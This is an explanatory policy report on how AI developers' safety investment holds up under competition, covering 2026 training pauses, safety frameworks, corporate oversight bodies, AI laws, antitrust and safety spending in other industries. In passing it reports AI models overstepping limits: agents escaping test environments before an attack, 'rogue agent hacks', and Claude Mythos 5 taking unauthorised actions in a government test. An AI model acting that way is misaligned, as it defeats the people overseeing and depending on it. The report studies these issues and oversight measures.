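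| September 1 | Confirmed that Astra was Critical, and said access to its most advanced cyber abilities would start with a small group |

OpenAI's documents attribute the two-week pause mainly to the attack. The preliminary rating led to extra restrictions and kept some Astra work on hold longer. The firm rating came four days after the largest run resumed.

It is debatable whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt until it had specified adequate safeguards. It did set new requirements before restarting the largest run, but in the meantime it kept training Astra at a smaller scale under stricter controls, so development slowed but did not stop. OpenAI had also expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but had not done so when Astra reached that level. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, complains that the company improvised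 its safeguards when it needed them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August.

Still, OpenAI gave up time in a tight race. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and extra safety work had delayed Astra's release by some weeks. OpenAI did not invoke its competitor clause in either account. It estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work being monitored, though this varies a good deal. Unlike the 2023 pledge, this spending grows as more chips run monitored models, without anyone having to argue for it in a quarterly budget meeting.

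Anthropic at first took the opposite position, saying in mid-August that its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its latest report, according to Axios. Around the start of September, it disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Its models had also been involved in incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. Since April, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, which is one of the few public figures for staff moving towards safety during a race.

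Anthropic's pause was discretionary, since none of the circumstances in which it promises to delay clearly applied. The immediate cause at both companies was a public failure. A visible failure changes a company's commercial incentives, because customers and governments may then punish it for not slowing down, and a rival with the same problem is less likely to race ahead. More than 1,100 employees of leading developers had also signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary, and some in the industry credited the letter for the pauses.

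These pauses are good evidence that companies sometimes slow down despite competition. They give little indication of whether companies would do so for dangers that have not yet embarrassed anyone, which a trigger should catch. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

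A trigger tied to capability did fire in November 2026. Anthropic's policy treats AI systems that automate AI research as a special danger, because they could bring on every other danger faster. The company counts the threshold as met in either of two cases:

1. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
2. It observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automation.

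Doubling means making as much progress in one year as would otherwise take two. It does not mean doubling each researcher's output, which might speed up progress much less. In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the definition further, so that the threshold would not be met if AI tools only made up for a slowdown elsewhere and overall progress stayed level.

Even so, Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a day earlier the company had published a safety document saying that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because only the safety document was assessing that particular model.

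Under the July version of the policy, once the threshold is met, Anthropic is to complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse records of all critical development activity, test its models systematically for hidden aims, and become better at defeating its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try. It is also to publish its progress, subject to review by at least one independent expert. Much of this work was already under way, and none of it requires the company to stop training.

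A delay would follow only under the conditions in the earlier table. Those cover models that Anthropic will "imminently develop" as well as existing ones, so its forecast could make them apply. But Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor was close behind, or strong evidence that all its competitors had contained the risk. Neither seems likely while OpenAI is close enough to compete for the same customers.

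Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making self-improving AI the core of its business plan, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get there. A developer that has told investors it must reach this threshold first is also poorly placed to treat it as an alarm.

### Anthropic's trust and founders' vote

If a company can rewrite its own promises, someone else may need the power to enforce them. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust for roughly this purpose. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the founders will still largely run Anthropic through a special class of shares.

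This protects Anthropic's leaders from shareholders, so investors will find it hard to overrule the founders if they want a costly pause. But the founders can use the same freedom to loosen a commitment. The February rewrite came before the company had any public shareholders, when the trust was already in place.

The trust's powers over safety decisions are mostly procedural. The board approves changes to the safety policy after consulting the trust. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. Normally, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether the safeguards are good enough. But if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that rivals are creating similar risks anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report. This exception is valuable because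 it adds a check when a tight race would most tempt the company to go ahead.

Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave, but thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. He notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. No public event has yet shown whether the trust would resist them.

### OpenAI's foundation

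OpenAI has an overseer with stronger formal powers. Not For Private Gain describes 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained when the company restructured in 2025. In decisions about safety and security, directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the nonprofit foundation's board can require safeguards or halt a release.

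The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said there had been no pushback. This is the clearest known case of a safety body inside a leading developer overriding a launch schedule, though the public does not know which models it held back, for how long, or how close a rival's launch was.

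Its independence is less convincing. Apart from Kolter, every member of the foundation's board also sits on the company's board. OpenAI had agreed that within a year of the restructuring it would appoint a second director who served only the foundation. Ten months in, by Not For Private Gain's count, it had not done so. The committee consists of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that it had its own staff. It is unclear whether anyone told the committee about the escapes from test environments that preceded the Hugging Face attack. The foundation owns a stake in OpenAI worth nearly $200 billion, so a long pause that reduced the company's value would also shrink the foundation's charitable budget.

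In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and Europe, while saying that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Not For Private Gain objects that the new document is weaker and omits the commitment to stop development at the Critical level. OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking the new framework, but its commitment to stop development, which competition strains most, remains voluntary.

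## What laws and government agreements require

A developer can rewrite its own safety framework but cannot change a law on its own. A law could therefore keep safety investment up during a race if it required a fixed amount, gave someone the power to enforce that requirement, and outlasted the government that passed it. The table applies these three tests to the main laws and agreements covering the largest developers.

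| Instrument | Safety effort it fixes | Who can enforce it | Largest penalty | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | None, though the code gives 20 business days as an example of enough testing time | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and withdrawal of the model | New EU legislation |
| California's SB 53 | None | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | Repeal, or a federal law that overrides it |
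| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Repeal, or a federal law that overrides it |
| White House accord of September 2026 | None | Nobody | None | A signatory's decision to ignore it |
| US testing before release, since June 2026 | None made public | Federal agencies, through export controls | Loss of public access to the model | A new executive order |

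### The European Union's duty to provide resources

The EU comes closest to regulating safety investment directly. Its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires a company's top management to oversee how much staff, money, computing power and information go to the people who manage systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. These resources must be "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models".

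This duty should grow with the danger. A developer whose new model is much better at hacking must provide more protection than before, even if its revenue has fallen or a rival is about to launch. But the developer first judges what is appropriate, partly by reference to best practice, which the code defines as whatever providers of such models accept as best. If every developer shortened its tests during a race, accepted practice could shift with them, weakening the standard when competition was most intense. A regulator could still object that the whole industry was falling short, because the code also requires appropriate measures to achieve their purpose.

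The code's appendix on testing requires developers to give evaluators enough time to design, run and analyse their tests, along with adequate compute, staff and engineering support. Outside evaluators are entitled to the same. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, but only as an example, so a developer that allows less time can argue that its methods are faster. Twenty business days is much longer than the few days OpenAI reportedly gave some testers in 2025, but shorter than the two months that passed before GPT-4's testers found some of its dangerous capabilities.

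The code also offers companies a standard way to divide responsibility for risk, under which one executive supports and monitors risk management and has no responsibility for research or products. OpenAI, which has signed the code, put its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety in 2026. To follow the standard arrangement, it would need to give the monitoring role to a different executive.

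Signing the code is voluntary. Companies use it to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance (Future of Life Institute, *Code of Practice Explorer*). The European Commission began enforcement on August 2, 2026 (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model directly, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026).

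The Commission can also make a company's own offers legally binding. If a developer under scrutiny offered to reserve a certain share of its compute for safety work, the Commission could accept the offer and make that share the company's legal minimum. The Commission would have to tie that minimum to a systemic risk, but it would not need a new law.

The AI Office's capacity is a weak point. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most advanced models as small, and cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The European Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice", but these may move more slowly than a race between developers. A developer must give the AI Office its safety report by the time it puts a model on the market, but it doesn't need the office's approval to release the model.

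A change of government in Washington would not end these EU duties, but the EU can delay its own rules. The European Commission reports that an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The duties on the most advanced models took effect on time.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to publish and follow their own framework for managing catastrophic risk, which makes the framework enforceable. The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than $10^{26}$ calculations. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The law lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including outside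 assessments and the company's internal use of its models, but the list does not include staff numbers or spending.

Under this law, a developer could be penalized for missing a number it committed to in its framework. OpenAI would have risked a penalty for failing to deliver its 2023 compute pledge if it had put the pledge in a framework, with a clear way of counting the compute. But a developer may change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law permits changes like Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which came with a long public explanation. Companies also have a reason to leave numbers out, since a broken promise of "adequate" staffing is much harder to prove than a broken promise of 200 people.

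The penalty is tiny for a company the size of Anthropic, which takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. The EU's maximum penalty, 3% of annual revenue, would be about $2 billion at that rate.

SB 53 may do more for safety staff by protecting whistleblowers. It bars developers from punishing employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the authorities. A cut to the safety budget would not by itself breach the law, so an employee who reported one would be protected only if they had reasonable cause to think that it created such a danger or broke the company's framework.

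New York's RAISE Act copies most of California's law. The framework duty in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) matches California's nearly word for word. The law firm Wiley notes two differences in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026): New York requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and it lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services add reporting requirements by regulation.

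That last power could be the most useful part of the act for protecting safety investment. The office might require developers to report their safety staff and compute every quarter under a single definition, which would supply the figures that companies now withhold. Large developers will also pay charges to cover the office's administrative costs, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. This should make the office's work less dependent on the state's budget.

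Congress could override both states' laws. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act soon after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, shows what might replace the state laws. It includes a section on bringing state laws about model development under federal control. Its rules on frameworks and penalties set no minimum for safety spending or staff. A violation could cost $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year, about half a percent of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

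Under the draft, licensed outside organisations would also judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate, which California's law does not require. Precautions would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, but a developer in a race has a strong incentive to overestimate those benefits. The federal centre that licenses these organisations would lose its legal basis after three years unless Congress renewed it, so the system could lapse when competition was most intense.

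### A third of the research budget

Lawmakers already had a specific spending target to consider. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2023 paper by Yoshua Bengio and others that was later published in *Science*, called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

They argued that many of the technical problems are unsolved and might require major advances. Until researchers solve them, developers must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind competitors who accept more risk. More research would make caution easier and so reduce the conflict between safety and speed. They warned that if safety stayed too difficult, only extreme government measures could prevent rivals from cutting corners. This argument supports spending early, which fits the finding from Gan's model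 that early cuts do more damage than late ones.

Anthropic, the only developer with a published figure, put about 6 percent of its research compute into safety in one week of July 2026. To reach the proposed third without cutting its other research, it would need nearly eight times as much safety compute. The proposal concerns budgets, and compute is only part of a budget, but the gap is probably large by any measure.

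A company could appear to close much of that gap by reclassifying product work, since "safety and ethical use" covers much of what customers already pay for. A one-third requirement, like any fixed share, would also let safety spending fall in a slump. Even honest compliance would achieve less than it seems to, because racing developers in Gan's model respond to a compulsory safety share by speeding up.

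The EU code, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the White House accord do not include the one-third figure or any other fraction for safety work. Legislators have instead required companies to describe their precautions and, in the EU, to make them appropriate. This is defensible because nobody knows how much safety work is enough, and a bad number could waste scarce researchers' time. But it means a company can halve its safety budget without clearly breaking any of these rules.

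### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems.
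2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the auditors.

A company has to pay people to do this, so the accord implies some safety investment. But it doesn't set an amount, and a team of three could count as the second layer as easily as a team of 300. It also doesn't limit how fast the companies develop new AI models, which is the gap that causes harm in Gan's model.

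Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. The text mentions that laws might eventually follow.

California's SB 53 could give the accord a little legal force. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely claimed to have all four layers might face a penalty, although one that openly dropped a layer would not.

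### When federal policy turns

US federal policy on advanced AI has changed direction twice since the start of 2025. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that in January 2025 Trump told officials to end the Biden administration's measures on advanced models. That July, his AI action plan described a race for global dominance and called for removing regulatory barriers to win it. This reasoning is procyclical because it treats stronger competition as a reason for fewer precautions.

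In June 2026 the government reversed course and increased its oversight of advanced models, after Anthropic revealed how good its Mythos model was at finding flaws in software. An executive order of June 2 let the National Security Agency decide which models were advanced enough to be covered and invited developers to submit them for testing before release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, which removed them from public access. It also reports that two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, then got clearance for a broad release on July 8.

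The center, a think tank critical of the administration, calls this a de facto licensing system, though the June order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. The center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it mainly objects that the president has taken control over the release of new models without explicit authority from Congress. It thinks secrecy makes this worse, since the government reportedly settled its testing framework in August but declined to publish it.

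The 2025 reversal probably removed little legal reason to employ safety staff. According to the center, Biden's 2023 order imposed only two main kinds of regulation on AI and cloud companies, both small compared with what came in 2026. The reversal had a larger effect on expectations, since a company could reasonably conclude that the federal government would not ask for test results soon. A company that let its testers go on that basis would have needed them back at short notice sixteen months later. Developers published no regular staff counts in this period, so it is impossible to tell whether any of them let testers go for this reason.

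Uncertain policy can be a reason to keep such a team as insurance. Suppose 100 testers cost $100 million a year, and having them ready would shorten a model's delay by two weeks if the government demanded tests. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $1.3 billion a week. If a delay costs the company a tenth of its revenue, the team saves about $260 million when the government demands tests. With these invented costs, the team pays for itself if the chance of a demand in any year is above about 38 percent.

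A company has more reason to keep its safety testers under a published standard, even a strict one, than when officials decide in secret or play favourites. If officials would delay the model half the time whatever the tests found, the expected saving from the testing team halves and the break-even chance rises to about 77 percent. The company might then do better to hire lobbyists.

The swings also affect which safety work survives. The government's new interest is mainly in cyberattacks, so testers in that field have become more valuable to a developer than researchers looking for hidden aims in models. Staff who set limits on how customers may use a model are in a weaker position. Klare reports that a presidential memorandum of June 6, which followed Anthropic's refusal to allow certain military uses, lets agencies end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the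 administration's policy. A developer could respond by moving people from usage policy to cyber testing without changing its total headcount.

### Antitrust and joint restraint

Developers could try to protect safety investment by agreeing on it among themselves, so that none would be at a disadvantage from acting alone. American competition law makes this risky. Felstead explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) that the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price fixing. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

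The legal risk depends on what the developers agree to do. Sharing test methods or accident reports resembles ordinary research cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models already available to the public, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain this limit. A joint pause is much harder to defend because it can look like an agreement to restrict output, a classic antitrust offence.

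An agreement that each developer spend at least 10 percent of its research effort on safety would probably fall between these. It would not directly limit what anyone produced, but it would raise every participant's costs and take resources from new AI models. The formal models suggest that limits on speed reduce risk most, but those agreements are also the most exposed to legal challenge.

Even one company's promise can raise antitrust problems. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Felstead argues that a promise only to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own decision rather than an agreement. But the other developer would presumably have to consent to the help, and the two might then have an illegal agreement to restrict output.

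Most safety agreements might survive in court, but Felstead warns that uncertainty alone can deter companies from making them. It could also discourage the conversations needed for a coordinated slowdown, if lawyers advise executives to say less about how they would respond to rivals pausing.

Congress could remove much of the antitrust risk. Felstead cites the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and limits the damages companies must pay if they lose. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, but Felstead proposes extending it to restrictions demonstrably linked to reducing risk, under a transparent process with a time limit and regular review. Another model is the full antitrust exemption Congress gave companies in 2015 for sharing information about cyber threats.

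Regulators could act sooner than Congress by publishing guidance on which kinds of cooperation they consider acceptable. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution but a difficult one in a gridlocked Congress, and suggests that regulators restore their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors and add explicit protection for safety research. An exemption could give companies cover to divide up a market or keep out smaller rivals, whereas guidance leaves regulators free to prosecute if that happens.

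Guidance is a weak foundation, though, for a commitment meant to last through a race. It does not bind courts or stop private plaintiffs from suing, and regulators can withdraw it when policy changes, as they did with the general guidelines in December 2024. A statute that imposed the same safety requirement on every developer would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a law and would not need to agree with one another.

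## Safety spending under financial pressure in other hazardous industries

No AI developer has published enough figures to show how its safety spending changes under pressure. Airlines, factories and mines have decades of accident records, which economists have used to test whether firms cut back on safety when money or time is short. Economists rarely see the spending itself, because companies don't generally track it (Cohn and Wardlaw 2016, *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*), so they infer it from accidents and injuries.

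### When money runs short

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) compared the accident rates of 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins (the share of revenue left after operating costs) in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin keeps the effect of accidents on profit out of the comparison. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, or one standard deviation, was associated with about 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the 1981 to 1986 accident rate, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

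Her basic estimate fell just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level. But the effect was larger and more precisely estimated when she compared each airline with itself in better and worse years, so it is unlikely to be explained by some airlines having managers who were good at both profits and safety.

The link was strongest at small airlines, where Rose's estimates imply that the same rise in margin went with 14 to 19 percent fewer accidents. She found no clear effect at the largest airlines. They may have had easier access to cash, or federal inspectors may have left them less room to cut safety spending. The second explanation would be good news for regulators, but Rose could not test it. The average airline had only 1.3 accidents a year, too few for her to rule out the same effect at airlines of every size.

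Cohn and Wardlaw matched injury records from 25,380 US workplaces between 2002 and 2009 to the accounts of the 2,251 firms that owned them. When a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation (about 22 percent of its assets), injuries at its workplaces were 5.6 percent higher the following year. Injuries were not associated with a firm's later debt, which is some evidence against injuries pushing firms into debt.

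Indebted firms may differ from others in ways the data don't capture. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore also studied three events that changed how much cash some firms had, for reasons probably unrelated to safety.

| Event | Workplaces compared | Injuries, for a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 tax break on foreign profits brought home | Owners with and without foreign profits | 8.7% fewer with more cash | The two groups may differ in unmeasured ways |
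| Credit crunch of 2007 and 2008 | Owners with much or little debt falling due | 11.9% more with less cash | Different industries, and injury trends that already differed |
| Oil price swings, 2002 to 2009 | Non-oil workplaces of oil companies and of other firms | 8.4% fewer with more cash | Only 150 affected workplaces, belonging to 19 firms |

The percentages are scaled to a one-standard-deviation change so that the events can be compared, which makes the effects look larger than they were. The tax break was worth only a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, so injuries at the affected workplaces fell by about 2.4 percent. None of the three comparisons would be convincing alone, but together they are fairly persuasive because the events affected largely unrelated sets of firms and the results all point the same way.

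These cuts may not have saved money. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that an extra injury costs a firm about $99,000 in lost value, though they advise treating that figure with caution. Because safety work pays off slowly, a firm short of cash may cut measures that would have paid for themselves later. Safety work that protects only people outside the firm does not earn the firm a return, even later.

*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that safety for rank-and-file workers worsens after a firm breaks the terms of a loan and its lenders gain control rights, apparently because the lenders press for lower costs. Contrary to Cohn and Wardlaw, an older study by Filer and Golbe found fewer safety violations at firms with more debt. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that that study's sample was small and that a firm can cut safety in ways that injure people without breaking a rule.

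### Close to a target

A firm with plenty of money can still be under pressure if it is about to miss a number that investors care about. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared injuries at firms that beat analysts' forecasts by no more than two cents a share with injuries at firms that missed them or beat them by more. The study used more than 35,000 yearly workplace records from 868 firms, covering 2002 to 2011.

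*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), the researchers' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that injury rates were about 12 percent higher at the firms that barely met their earnings forecasts. Among those firms, injuries were higher where discretionary spending had fallen and where each employee produced more. Managers seem to have met the forecasts partly by spending less on things like training and supervision, and partly by making people work faster or longer.

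The main doubt is about how Caskey and Ozel identified pressure. A firm that cut its training budget and still missed the forecast falls in the comparison group, which would hide some of the effect. Firms that land on their forecasts may also differ from others in ways unrelated to safety. Discretionary spending is a broad category, so Caskey and Ozel could not show that safety budgets in particular had shrunk.

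Still, this is the pattern we would expect from Dafoe's definition of competitive pressure. A few cents matter most to a firm close to its forecast, just as a month matters most to a developer level with its rival. Airlines show a similar pattern. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a study by Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when their results were much better or worse than in the recent past, and each 10 percent deviation from the profit goal went with a 7 percent lower likelihood of an accident.

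This partly contradicts Rose, since very poor financial results should mean less money for safety. She modeled accidents as rising or falling steadily with profit, so her analysis could not have detected a peak in the middle. Her study period also ends four years before Madsen's begins.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* lists later studies on related questions. Injury rates were 10 percent higher at companies targeted by short sellers, who bet on a falling share price. US firms released 15 percent more toxins in quarters when they were close to their earnings forecasts than in quarters when they were well below or well above them, so some of the harm falls on people outside the firm. Safety improved in the two years after private-equity firms bought public companies. Such buyouts usually add a lot of debt, so this last result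 is hard to reconcile with Cohn and Wardlaw, unless escaping quarterly forecasts improved safety more than the debt harmed it.

### When business is good

If more money makes firms safer, injuries should fall in a boom, yet injury rates across whole economies tend to rise. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, explain why with data from US metal mines. A rise in the world price of a mine's metal gives the owner more money for safety, but it also makes every hour spent on safety more expensive in lost output. In their model, the effect of the price $p$ on accidents $A$ has three parts:

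$$\frac{dA}{dp} = A_q\frac{dq}{dp} + A_T\frac{dT}{dq}\frac{dq}{dp} + A_E\frac{dE}{dp}$$

Here $q$ is output, $T$ is safety training and $E$ is safety equipment, and $A_q$, $A_T$ and $A_E$ are the changes in accidents from a small increase in each.

1. The mine produces more, and faster work causes more accidents.
2. Training takes workers away from production, so the mine does less of it, and accidents rise again.
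3. The mine can afford better equipment, which reduces accidents.

Theory does not determine which effect is larger. Charles and colleagues used quarterly prices for 16 metals over three decades and found that a 1 percent price rise led to 0.15 percent more injuries and illnesses per full-time worker. At that rate, a 50 percent price rise would lead to about 6 percent more injuries and illnesses. Inspectors also found more violations of safety rules when prices rose, including more that they attributed to the employer's negligence or wilful acts.

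The researchers then isolated the effect of money. Many mines belong to companies that also mine other metals. When the price of one of those other metals rises, the company has more cash to share among its mines, but an hour of training at a mine that doesn't produce that metal costs no more than before. Injuries at those mines fell. The effect of money found by Rose, and by Cohn and Wardlaw, was therefore real, but when demand for a mine's own product rises, the cost of lost time outweighs the benefit of extra cash.

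Among these industries, mining during a price boom most resembles AI development during a race, because companies in both have plenty of cash and delays are very expensive. The split between training and equipment also supports the earlier expectation that developers in a tighter race would cut testing time before headcount.

### Columbia and Texas City

The statistics can show that injuries rise under financial pressure, but not how a budget decision leads to a disaster. Two official investigations looked closely at how that happens.

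The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), NASA's organisational culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". The board also traced the accident "in part" to the policy environment after the Cold War. Without the Soviet rivalry, NASA could no longer win budget increases, but it kept its ambitions. The shuttle programme lost 40 percent of its purchasing power over a decade, and NASA repeatedly took money from it to cover cost overruns on the space station. NASA also shrank the shuttle workforce and handed responsibilities, including safety oversight, to contractors.

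NASA was also short of time because it had committed to delivering a section of the station by a fixed date. The board called this deadline artificial and blamed it for intense schedule pressure. NASA was not racing a rival to meet the deadline, and its budget had fallen because the space race was over.

After the shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, a presidential commission recommended that NASA create a safety office with its own staff and direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but left each space flight centre's safety staff reporting to that centre's director. In 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found only "the vestiges of a once robust systems safety program". A reform that follows a disaster can weaken if the people it is meant to restrain still control the safety staff.

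In March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower, and flammable liquid erupted from a stack that had no flare to burn it off safely. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that "cost-cutting, failure to invest and production pressures" from BP's executives had impaired safety at the refinery.

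In 1999, soon after merging with Amoco, BP told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25 percent. The Texas City refinery, which Amoco had owned, nearly met that target. Its spending on equipment to keep the plant safe and legally compliant fell by 45 percent in a year, and its central training staff shrank from 28 people in 1998 to eight in 2004. Merritt (2007), who chaired the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, told Congress that BP had also removed one of two control board operators to save money. In late 2004 BP asked for another 25 percent cut, and the refinery's manager got less than half of that money restored. According to EHS Today's *CSB*, BP disputed that budget cuts had harmed safety.

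A shortage of money did not cause the second cut. In 2004 the refinery made a profit of over $1 billion, its highest ever and the most of any BP refinery.

The refinery's maintenance spending and injury rate, the two obvious things to monitor, would both have misled an outsider. Maintenance spending rose by 33 percent in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase paid for breakdowns. The rate of personal injuries was reportedly the "best ever" in July 2004, but the number of leaks and other releases of hazardous material rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The same problem could affect the statistical studies of workplaces, because injury rates can improve while the risk of a catastrophe grows.

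The board recommended that federal rules require companies to review the safety effects of organisational changes, including budget cuts. Companies could still make cuts, but they would have to record the possible effects, and inspectors could later read that record.

### Fixed minimums and protected funds

Some safety protections don't depend on a manager's judgement when money is short. US nuclear regulations have long required a plant with one operating reactor to have at least two senior operators and two other licensed operators on site for every shift. An owner losing money can close the plant, as the owner of Kewaunee in Wisconsin did in 2013, but can't run it with fewer than these four operators.

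Nobody has a good estimate of how many accidents this rule prevents, because it covers every plant and there are none without it to compare. It also protects only control-room jobs from cuts. Owners have more freedom to cut engineers and maintenance workers, and the effects of those cuts may take years to show.

California's limits on how many patients a hospital nurse may care for are easier to evaluate, because most states have no such limits. Since 2004 the state has required at least one nurse for every two patients in intensive care, and since 2005 at least one for every five on general medical and surgical wards. Linda Aiken and colleagues surveyed nurses in 2006 and found that those in California cared for about one patient fewer than nurses in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Hospitals with fewer patients per nurse also had lower death rates, but they may be better in other ways too.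 Andrew Cook and colleagues compared California hospitals before and after the law. They found that staffing rose in hospitals where it had been too low, but patient safety, as they measured it, did not improve more in those hospitals than in others.

The minimum clearly protected staffing levels, but its effect on patients is less certain. It was also hard to remove for convenience. When the governor tried to postpone the stricter ward limit in late 2004, nurses sued and a court stopped him. But during the Covid surge of December 2020, the state temporarily let hospitals assign more patients per nurse than the limits allowed, because there were not enough nurses. A staffing minimum can be suspended when demand peaks unless extra staff have been trained beforehand.

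Nuclear plant owners generally build up the money for dismantling a reactor during its working life, in a trust outside their control, and report on it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at least every two years. The trust is not allowed to invest in the owner's own securities, whereas Anthropic's planned public benefit fund would hold Anthropic shares. The trusts can still lose value in the market. After the crash of 2008, the commission had to ask the owners of more than a dozen plants how they would make up shortfalls. It has also loosened the legal limits on what the money is for, by granting exemptions that let owners spend it on managing used fuel.

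Even relatively weak protections seem to help. In Caskey and Ozel's data, the link between meeting forecasts and injuries was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries raised a firm's insurance costs more, and at firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. In each case, someone outside management made injuries more expensive or harder to ignore.

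### What carries over to AI developers

The finding about earnings forecasts may soon apply directly to AI developers. Once Anthropic and OpenAI have public shareholders, analysts will publish forecasts of their quarterly results. The founders' votes would protect Anthropic's managers from being replaced, but not from a falling share price, which matters to a company that pays staff in shares and needs to raise more money. Cutting safety research that brings in no revenue would be an easy way to add the few cents per share needed to meet a forecast.

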